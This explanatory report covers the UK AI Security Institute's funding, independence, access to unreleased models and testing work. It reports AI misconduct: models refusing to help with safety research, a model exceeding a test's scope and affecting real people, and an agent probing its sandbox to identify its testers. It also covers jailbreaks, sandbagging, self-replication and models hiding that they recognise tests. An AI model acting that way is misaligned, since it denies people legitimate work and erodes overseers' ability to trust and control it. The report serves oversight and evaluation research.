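The same Budget paid for other bodies with related work, including a new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). AISI researches how people could lose control of AI, but ministers gave the new unit the job of responding to incidents.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more resources than its budget shows, because it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. These include the AI Research Resource, a group of computers for British researchers, and a programme to build a much larger supercomputer. AISI shares these facilities and does not own them, so the £1.5 billion is not comparable with its annual budget.

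AISI is well funded for a safety institute. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. AISI's planned annual budget of £60 million is roughly eight times as much. But the companies it tests spend far more. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold for regulating a developer is more than ten times AISI's budget.

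AISI does not need to match that spending, since testing a model costs much less than making one, but it has to compete with the companies for staff.

### Hiring against the companies

AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year. That is far more than most civil servants earn, but The Star reports that many of the institute's employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. AISI's entire planned annual budget would pay for fewer than 30 researchers at $3 million each.

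The institute therefore needs people who will accept much lower pay, at least for a while. Some call such a stint a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. AISI can offer such people early access to models from several rival companies, which a job at one of those companies would not provide. It can also offer influence on government. AISI says it was designed "like a startup in the government", combining the authority of government with the agility of a startup.

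Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that AISI has been effective at bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. The size of its technical staff supports this view, though a headcount doesn't show how long people stay or whether the most experienced leave first. They also warn against spreading these specialists across too many jobs, and say AISI should avoid funding research, for example. AISI already funds some research, with more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

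### Independence from the companies

According to The Star, AISI exists partly because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, at a 2023 meeting that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak argues that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework".

Several of the people at the institute who now check AI companies' work used to work for those companies. Leung led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by mid-2026.

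Selling shares removes a direct financial interest, but not friendships or the hope of a future job. People on a tour of duty expect to leave, and the companies whose models they have tested are obvious next employers. Civil service rules can make departing officials wait before taking a new job or ban them from lobbying, but current staff may still wonder who might employ them next.

By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, which is some evidence against favouritism. Its testers were evidently not ignoring their former colleagues' mistakes, and may even be better at finding them because they know how the companies work. Any undue leniency would more probably show in how hard AISI pressed a company to fix a problem, or in what it told the public.

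The institute's reliance on developers' goodwill threatens its independence more than its staff's previous jobs do. A company that AISI had embarrassed could be slower to share its next model. AISI's managers know this when they decide how to word a report, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had softened it.

AISI also depends on the companies for information about how they build models, and accounts differ on how much it gets. The institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches", but The Star reports that AISI researchers are not told how the top models are trained and created. Both accounts could be true if companies explain their safety methods but keep their training methods secret.

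Ministers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. The package that included AISI's extra £120 million also included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. AISI receives neither the lab's funding nor the credits. But the credits could be worth more than three years of AISI's planned budget, and the government that accepted them also runs AISI, which tests the two companies' models.

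The same people may also have to promote AI and look for its dangers. While Leung was AISI's technology chief, her other job included advising on economic growth, and Narayan credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. The Cabinet Office is now responsible both for AISI and for spreading AI through the civil service. DSIT had a similar mix of duties, so this conflict existed before the move and continues after it.

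### Who decides what the public learns

Because AISI is part of a government department, ministers can decide whether and when it publishes. For example, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned Burnham about AI's risks on 29 November. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day and had AISI publish it.

According to The Straits Times, the directors wrote in the letter that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

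AISI can issue a frank warning from inside government, but this one helped Burnham, who was calling for an international agreement on AI. A more revealing case would be if AISI found serious flaws in a system that ministers had just bought for public services, because it would need those ministers' consent to publish.

Ministers can also use AISI's publications to support their own announcements. In his October speech, Narayan said the institute would publish its first view on technical standards that afternoon. This brings AISI's work more attention, but makes it harder for readers to separate the scientists' judgement from the government's policy.

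The Star reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether AISI has withheld a result to protect the public or to avoid embarrassing a company. Totals would be safer to publish than methods. For example, AISI could report each year how many serious flaws developers left unfixed when they released their models.

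AISI can publish quickly when it chooses to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days later, and security experts cited them widely.

### What Parliament can check

Parliament holds AISI to account mainly through ministers. MPs can ask ministers about its work, and select committees can invite its officials to give evidence, though civil servants speak to committees on their ministers' behalf. AISI has no legal duty to send Parliament an annual report. Its budget is a single line in DSIT's research plans. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's testing found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, citing DSIT's own annual report.

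Committees can question a reorganisation, but often only after ministers have made it. The Science and Technology Committee can criticise the one that moved AISI but cannot reverse it. Its *Machinery of government changes* (2026) includes a letter that three ministers sent on 8 September, nearly seven weeks after the Cabinet Office announced the move. A week after the letter, the committee heard from six witnesses from outside government, including Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, and Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society.

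Secret work is harder still for MPs to examine. Most select committees do not normally see classified material, and AISI works with the national security agencies. If AISI privately warned ministers about a model and they did nothing, MPs might never learn of it.

### What AISI gains from being inside government

Secrecy also helps AISI's work. The institute employs people from the intelligence agencies and works with those agencies to identify new threats. If the agencies learn that a hostile state is trying to use AI for a particular kind of attack, AISI can test whether models would help with it. A university or charity with equally good scientists would seldom get that information.

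AISI also started work quickly, because ministers did not have to wait for Parliament to pass a law. Its November letter showed that it has the Prime Minister's attention. A regulator established by law could probably publish against ministers' wishes more easily, but might find it harder to see the Prime Minister at short notice.

The 2026 reorganisation shows one drawback. James Ball quotes a consultant who works closely with the government and had given up on getting any work done before September or October, "while everyone shuffles the deckchairs". The consultant was describing digital policy in general, and AISI may have been less affected. But the disruption came in the same summer that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when ministers had good reason to want AISI to be free to concentrate on its work.

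Political attention also brings AISI extra tasks. Ministers now want it to help other governments and develop international standards as well as test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to support Britain's private AI testing firms, but acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen its remit. More money helps with this work only if AISI can find enough people to do it.

Influence that depends on personal appointments can also disappear quickly. Leung held two full-time jobs, helping to run AISI and advising the Prime Minister on AI. When she stepped back, the Cabinet Office said Burnham would get a new adviser "in due course", and no rule requires that person to come from AISI.

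## How the institute gets access to models

AISI's access to unreleased models is voluntary and began with public promises. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley summit that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, agreed with Britain, the United States and other governments to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The agreement set no deadlines or penalties.

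The companies were slow to give AISI access to their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet done so. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected that companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country. Cooperation improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint reports.

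The government then signed memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both memoranda cover the use of AI in public services as well as safety. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with AISI in December 2025, which AISI describes as an expansion of their existing collaboration. The company agreed to share models, data and ideas for joint research, for example on how to monitor a model's reasoning. These commitments do not prevent Google DeepMind from releasing a model that AISI has never tested.

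### What developers hand over

Developers of closed models normally keep the weights on their own servers and let testers send requests to the model, much as paying customers do. The main difference is that testers may get an early version of the model, or one without some of its safeguards.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, with the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the filters would otherwise have blocked some of the behaviour the testers wanted to measure. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI also tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its generally available models.

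Companies share some technical information too. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given AISI and the American institute prototypes of new safeguards and several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully guarded. It had also shared documents on how the safeguards worked and the scores its filters assigned to messages. Developers share most when they want help finding holes in their safeguards.

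The published memoranda set out general aims and leave the terms of each test to private arrangements. The terms accepted by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, give an idea of what these arrangements can look like. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final version (METR, 2026).

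Ten business days is a short time to test a general-purpose model, and some testers get less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with months for GPT-4. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week as the model's release, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. If AISI did not start earlier, OpenAI had little time to fix anything the testers found.

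Some of AISI's results reach the public in the system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and monitorability. AISI also publishes its own reports, which give it more control over the wording. Its report on Astra's unsanctioned attacks came out on 28 September, 25 days after the system card, so anyone deciding in early September whether to use Astra would have had to rely on OpenAI's document.

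### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose a tester asks a finished product for help breaking into a company's network, and the product refuses. The model may lack the ability to help, or it may have the ability but be blocked by a filter. A tester with only a customer's access often can't tell which, and the difference matters because someone may later find a jailbreak.

Removing the safeguards helps separate the two explanations and shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the filters or stealing the model. Theft is a realistic worry. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, quotes Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's former chief scientist, as saying that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. But a test without safeguards is weak evidence of what ordinary users can get from a model. AISI's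 *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public deployment.

Testers learn most when they have access to the model both with and without its safeguards. If the model can plan an attack without them but refuses with them, public safety depends on the safeguards, and testers should spend their remaining time trying to break them.

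Testers can also assess a model's monitorability if they have access to its written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a person or another AI system can sometimes spot misconduct by reading that text. Monitorability is the extent to which this works. Customers often see only a summary of the reasoning, so testers usually need the developer's help to study it. AISI assessed monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and also for GPT-5.6, as OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card.

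Testers can misread good results if they don't know how a model was trained. The model may do well on a safety test because its developer trained it on very similar situations, and it may behave worse in unfamiliar ones. Testers can reduce this problem by writing new tests and keeping them secret, but only the developer knows what was in the training data.

With a model's weights, AISI could retrain it to bring out hidden abilities or study its internal workings. AISI already has the weights of open-weight models and doesn't need anyone's permission to use them. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every closed developer denied AISI access, it could still study similar hacking abilities in open models, but only months after those abilities had reached the market.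 That would be too late to advise the developer that first reached them on its safeguards, or to give defenders early warning.

### Models that stay inside the company

Voluntary testing is usually tied to a planned release. AISI may therefore never get access to a model that a company uses only internally, or may get access after the company's staff have used it for weeks.

Companies publish some information about these models, but it is self-reported. The GPT-6 Astra system card has a section on internal deployment and another on OpenAI's use of internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool, to forecast how the model might misbehave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment.

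Early access to the model would only partly solve this. The risk from an internal model also depends on how many copies are running, which systems they can change and whether anyone reads the logs. AISI could test the same model in a simulated company, but that would not show whether staff at the real company had let an agent edit its own monitoring software.

The Mythos 5 incident shows why it matters who holds the records. In nine of AISI's 43 test runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Because AISI ran the tests, it had the evidence and was able to publish it on 4 August. Anthropic later analysed the nine transcripts and published its assessment alongside an independent report. If a model did the same during a company's internal work, the company would hold the logs and could decide whether AISI saw them.

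### Why companies agree

AISI offers developers free testing that draws on its links with the intelligence agencies. Fixing a flaw before release is also cheaper and less embarrassing than fixing it after criminals find it.

Companies also gain a reputation for openness by letting AISI test their models. They can gain it even when the results are unflattering, because many readers of a system card will notice only that the tests took place.

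Some companies probably also hope to avoid legislation, as Araujo and colleagues suspected when they studied the first safety institutes. If voluntary testing works, ministers have less reason to make it compulsory. This motive weakens if companies stop expecting the law that Labour promised. The memoranda on public services also give developers a commercial reason to stay on good terms with ministers.

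Cooperation also has drawbacks, such as delays and the risk of leaks, and companies have resisted when they thought a government was asking for too much. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners as part of a US government review. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The article describes Meta as the only holdout among the large developers that the US government had asked for early access.

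### The interruption of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others.

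A week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. According to Jones, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

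The evidence suggests that Anthropic was not punishing AISI when it withheld Mythos 5.1, even though AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's misconduct only four weeks before the release. Anthropic had limited the new model to American organisations, so other foreign bodies went without it too. The company also had reason to be careful with the US government, which in June had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

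On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

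The Americans said they wanted to secure their own systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, links the request to cybersecurity concerns after a series of incidents. The reasoning makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so Britain has the same reason to want early access.

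Officially, the White House had asked for a delay, and AISI could test a model once the American review was over. This may be why AISI was able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. But a delay can stop AISI from influencing a release just as a ban would. Under a voluntary scheme created in June, American officials ask companies for their most powerful models 30 days before release. If the officials used all 30 days, AISI would have no time left to test a model before its release.

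Stan reports that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that in the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments to "pace the frontier".

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher writes that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied privately. The White House gave no public reason. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international safety work, and notes that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents.

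The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's difficulties with Anthropic lasted longer, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. It is also unclear when the White House first made its request. Butcher says the request led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, whereas Stan says only that Anthropic was already holding it back when the request became public. The official's remark about a standing policy suggests that Anthropic may have known what Washington wanted before September.

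### Which models went untested

Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case, because AISI's director acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The evidence on later models is weaker. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links three models released on 22 September to the White House request, but neither company confirmed that AISI had lacked access to them. Two more releases came before the reversal. Constantin (2026) reported the first on 28 September in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers the second.

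| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | By 28 September | Not confirmed |
| Update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 7 October | Not confirmed |

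The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 matters beyond its few vetted users because Fable 5.1, which anyone could use, is the same model with tighter safeguards. AISI could test Fable 5.1 as a customer after its release, but without Mythos 5.1 it would have had trouble separating the model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and that its cyber capabilities were the strongest of any model the company had released.

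Other outsiders did test some of these models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says external evaluators, including METR and a firm called Frontier Design, examined that model before release. METR looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not assess its alignment. METR's findings could not replace AISI's work on hacking and weapons.

### Whether a British law would have helped

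Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. A law could require companies to give AISI each new model before offering it in Britain. Whether such a law would have helped in September depends on the model and on how far the US government was prepared to go.

A legal duty to give the institute access to models released in Britain would probably not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that version there. A duty that covered releases abroad would run into the limits of British jurisdiction.

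A British law might have made a difference for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, because Anthropic put them on general release and press reports mostly describe the American intervention as a request. Anthropic could have told the White House that the law required it to let AISI test the models before selling them in Britain. A company that wanted to cooperate with AISI might have welcomed the requirement.

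But the US government could have responded by turning its request into an order. It had restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June, so the threat was credible. Under such an order, Anthropic would have had to break American law, break British law or keep the models out of Britain, and it would almost certainly have kept them out. British ministers could then have enforced their rule, leaving British businesses without models that their competitors had, or granted an exemption. Pressure from those businesses would have pushed ministers towards an exemption.

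Britain has more leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. But its parent company is American and has far more to lose from a dispute with the US government than from one with the British government.

A more modest legal duty could have worked even under an American ban. Britain could require any company that releases a model there without first giving it to AISI to tell the institute and explain why. The public learned about both the missing model and the White House's request from newspapers. With prompt notice, AISI could at least have planned to test the public version on the day it came out, and ministers could have started lobbying sooner.

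Lobbying restored access faster than a court case probably would have. By 1 December, AISI was again publishing tests of OpenAI's latest models with their safeguards disabled. But the administration reversed its policy after private talks, and it could do so again. Since the obstacle came from Washington, a written agreement for British and American officials to test new models at the same time would address it more directly than a British duty on the companies.

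## How the institute tests models and what it has found

AISI measures what models can do, how well their safeguards hold, and how they behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. In one capability evaluation, in April 2026, it tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public.

### From a risk to a published result

An evaluation starts with a particular risk. For Mythos Preview, AISI's testers wanted to know whether the model could break into a computer network by itself.

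AISI can't let a model attack a real company, so it uses tasks that resemble real attacks. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. AISI grades these challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them, from almost none to more than ten years. It also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blogger's summary of the results, a range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

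Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. A language model only produces text, so they connect it to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. A weak scaffold can lead testers to underestimate a model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also needed only about 13 per cent as much text processing as the original to reach a 25 per cent success rate.

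Scoring a capture-the-flag challenge is easy, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the whole network in The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

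Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model, which AISI tested the following month, solved the same range in six of ten attempts. That improvement alone could have been luck. But the newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Together, the two results were stronger evidence of real progress than either was alone.

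AISI has published statistical tools for this problem. One of them, optstop, stops testing where the estimates are already precise and continues where results are uncertain, to avoid wasting computing power.

Finally, the testers have to explain what the result means outside the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". But the simulated network had no active defenders, who might notice an intruder in a real company and shut it out. Quinn points out in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The evaluation was therefore much better evidence about neglected networks than about well-guarded ones, such as a bank's.

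### Comparing models with scientists and novices

Biology and chemistry are harder to score, because a good answer to a laboratory question can take many forms. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and put them to both models and people with doctorates. The experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By late 2025 the best models exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60 per cent in relative terms, which in biology means a score of about 61 per cent.

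Answering questions is also very different from doing an experiment, so AISI asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Other AI models grade the protocols on a ten-point scale. A score below five means something essential is missing and the experiment could not work. Because AI graders can be wrong, scientists checked the scores by trying some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models began producing feasible protocols in late 2024.

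AISI has also compared how people perform with and without a model, which addresses Guha and colleagues' doubt about whether chatbots add much to what people can already find. Non-experts writing a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one if they used frontier models rather than only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in five people succeeded with only the internet, for example, slightly more than half would succeed with a model.

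This is good evidence that models help people plan, but weaker evidence that they help people make a weapon, since carrying out a protocol takes practical skill. In other studies, AISI found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had a model to consult. Those who consulted it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed, though this could be partly because persistent people ask more questions and finish more experiments.

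### Inspect, the testing software

AISI runs evaluations with Inspect, a software framework it released in April 2024 for anyone to use. Inspect handles the routine parts of a test, such as sending a model its instructions, letting it use tools, continuing a conversation over several turns and passing an answer to another model for grading. Researchers can then spend their time on the tasks instead of rebuilding this software.

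In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. Later additions help testers run agents in isolated environments and search the long records of what an agent did. In June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, which contains more of the software behind its evaluations.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's tools. AISI also showed the Playbook to its foreign counterparts in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed their first joint guidance on good testing practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

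Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test. But AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can inspect the software but still have to trust AISI about many of the most important results.

### What the first two years of tests found

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 was AISI's first public account of trends across its evaluations. It draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems over two years. Unless otherwise noted, testers ran each task ten times on each model.

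| Task | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that would take a person over an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Cyber tasks for someone with up to a year's experience | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Simplified tests of self-replication | 5% in 2023 | 60% |

Self-replication is when a model copies itself onto other computers, which could make it hard to shut down. AISI tests the skills this would require, and in 2025 it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to do it. It also had no evidence of models spontaneously sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose, though they could sometimes do so when testers told them to.

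Models still failed at many long tasks. For example, they could find DNA sequences in online databases but often put them together in the wrong order. In one of the cyber ranges, models increasingly captured the easiest of the first three flags but rarely the next two. But four months later, Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated network.

To test safeguards, AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. By the time of the report, they had found one for every system they had tested, though the effort required had risen. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat the newer one's. The jailbreaks worked on 98 per cent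 of harmful requests to the older system and 89 per cent of those to the newer one.

This is encouraging, but it compares only two systems, in one of the best-defended areas. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on other systems released at about the same time, and protection outside biology was often much weaker. An answer to a harmful request may be wrong or useless to a novice, so the percentages don't measure danger directly. A novice would also probably need far longer than AISI's experts to find a similar jailbreak.

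In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one become a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength.

The report calls the two systems Model A and Model B, because AISI did not want to rank developers. This probably makes it easier for companies to cooperate. But a hospital choosing between two suppliers could not use the report to tell which had the weaker safeguards.

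AISI also studies how models affect ordinary users. It found that more than a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that models were becoming more persuasive.

### Faster progress in 2026

AISI tracks models' hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, The Decoder reports, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

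AISI describes these measurements as inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and it easily completes others that people find hard. Many of the human times behind the 2025 estimate were also expert estimates rather than measurements, so the exact doubling time is much less certain than the fact that models have improved quickly.

GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A government could not have contained the new abilities by persuading only Anthropic to be careful.

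Open-weight models were catching up too. AISI measured their lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In a joint test with its American counterpart, the institute found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

If a regulator could block the release of the best closed model, this gap might give defenders about half a year to repair their systems before anyone could download a model with similar hacking abilities. That is enough time to fix urgent flaws in widely used software, but perhaps not to replace a hospital's old computers. This estimate assumes that no rival company releases a comparable closed model sooner.

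AISI has looked for ways to make open models safer. In October 2026 it reported on developers' attempts to remove dangerous material from the training data of open protein models. Removing the material worked as a safeguard and could be done selectively, but further training could sometimes undo the effect.

### When tests understate ability

A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success, because a model that fails to break into a simulated network might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more time.

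Longer tests cost more because an agent uses computing power for as long as it works, so testers normally set a limit. In July 2026 AISI showed that raising this limit changed both the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and how fast the frontier appeared to move. This is a problem for any rule that depends on a measured capability. A regulator that tested a model with little computing power could conclude that it was below a danger threshold when a well-funded attacker could get it to do much more.

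Results also go out of date when the developer changes the model. AISI's first results for Mythos Preview applied to the version it had in April, but in May it tested a stronger version with the same name. Someone still relying on the April report would have wrongly thought that the model could not complete Cooling Tower.

Testers would underestimate a model that did badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that compared ten methods for detecting it. The lack of evidence that models sandbag spontaneously is reassuring only to the extent that testers would notice if they did.

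### Models that suspect a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. This matters more for alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance, than for hacking challenges, in which the model is openly trying to succeed.

AISI tests whether models that developers might use for their own safety research would sabotage it, since secret sabotage could make later models more dangerous. In these tests, the model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company. In April 2026 AISI described running an expanded version of the test on early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and on two models already on the market. An earlier round on four models had found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with safety research.

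A model that behaves well in a test may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised the test and behaved accordingly. AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that it is hard to tell which. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed that it thought it was being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its suspicion in 11 per cent of interactions. Testers who relied on the newer model's disclosures would have missed most of its awareness of being tested.

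AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents findings from its testing of models before release. A Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), reports that by December 2026 a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one test.

A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to what testers need to know. In 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, an AI judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour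 changed, or in which direction. If awareness made the model more careful, its test results would overstate how carefully it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

More realistic tests should help, but models can be good at working out where they are. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated part of its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

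### Models that cheat

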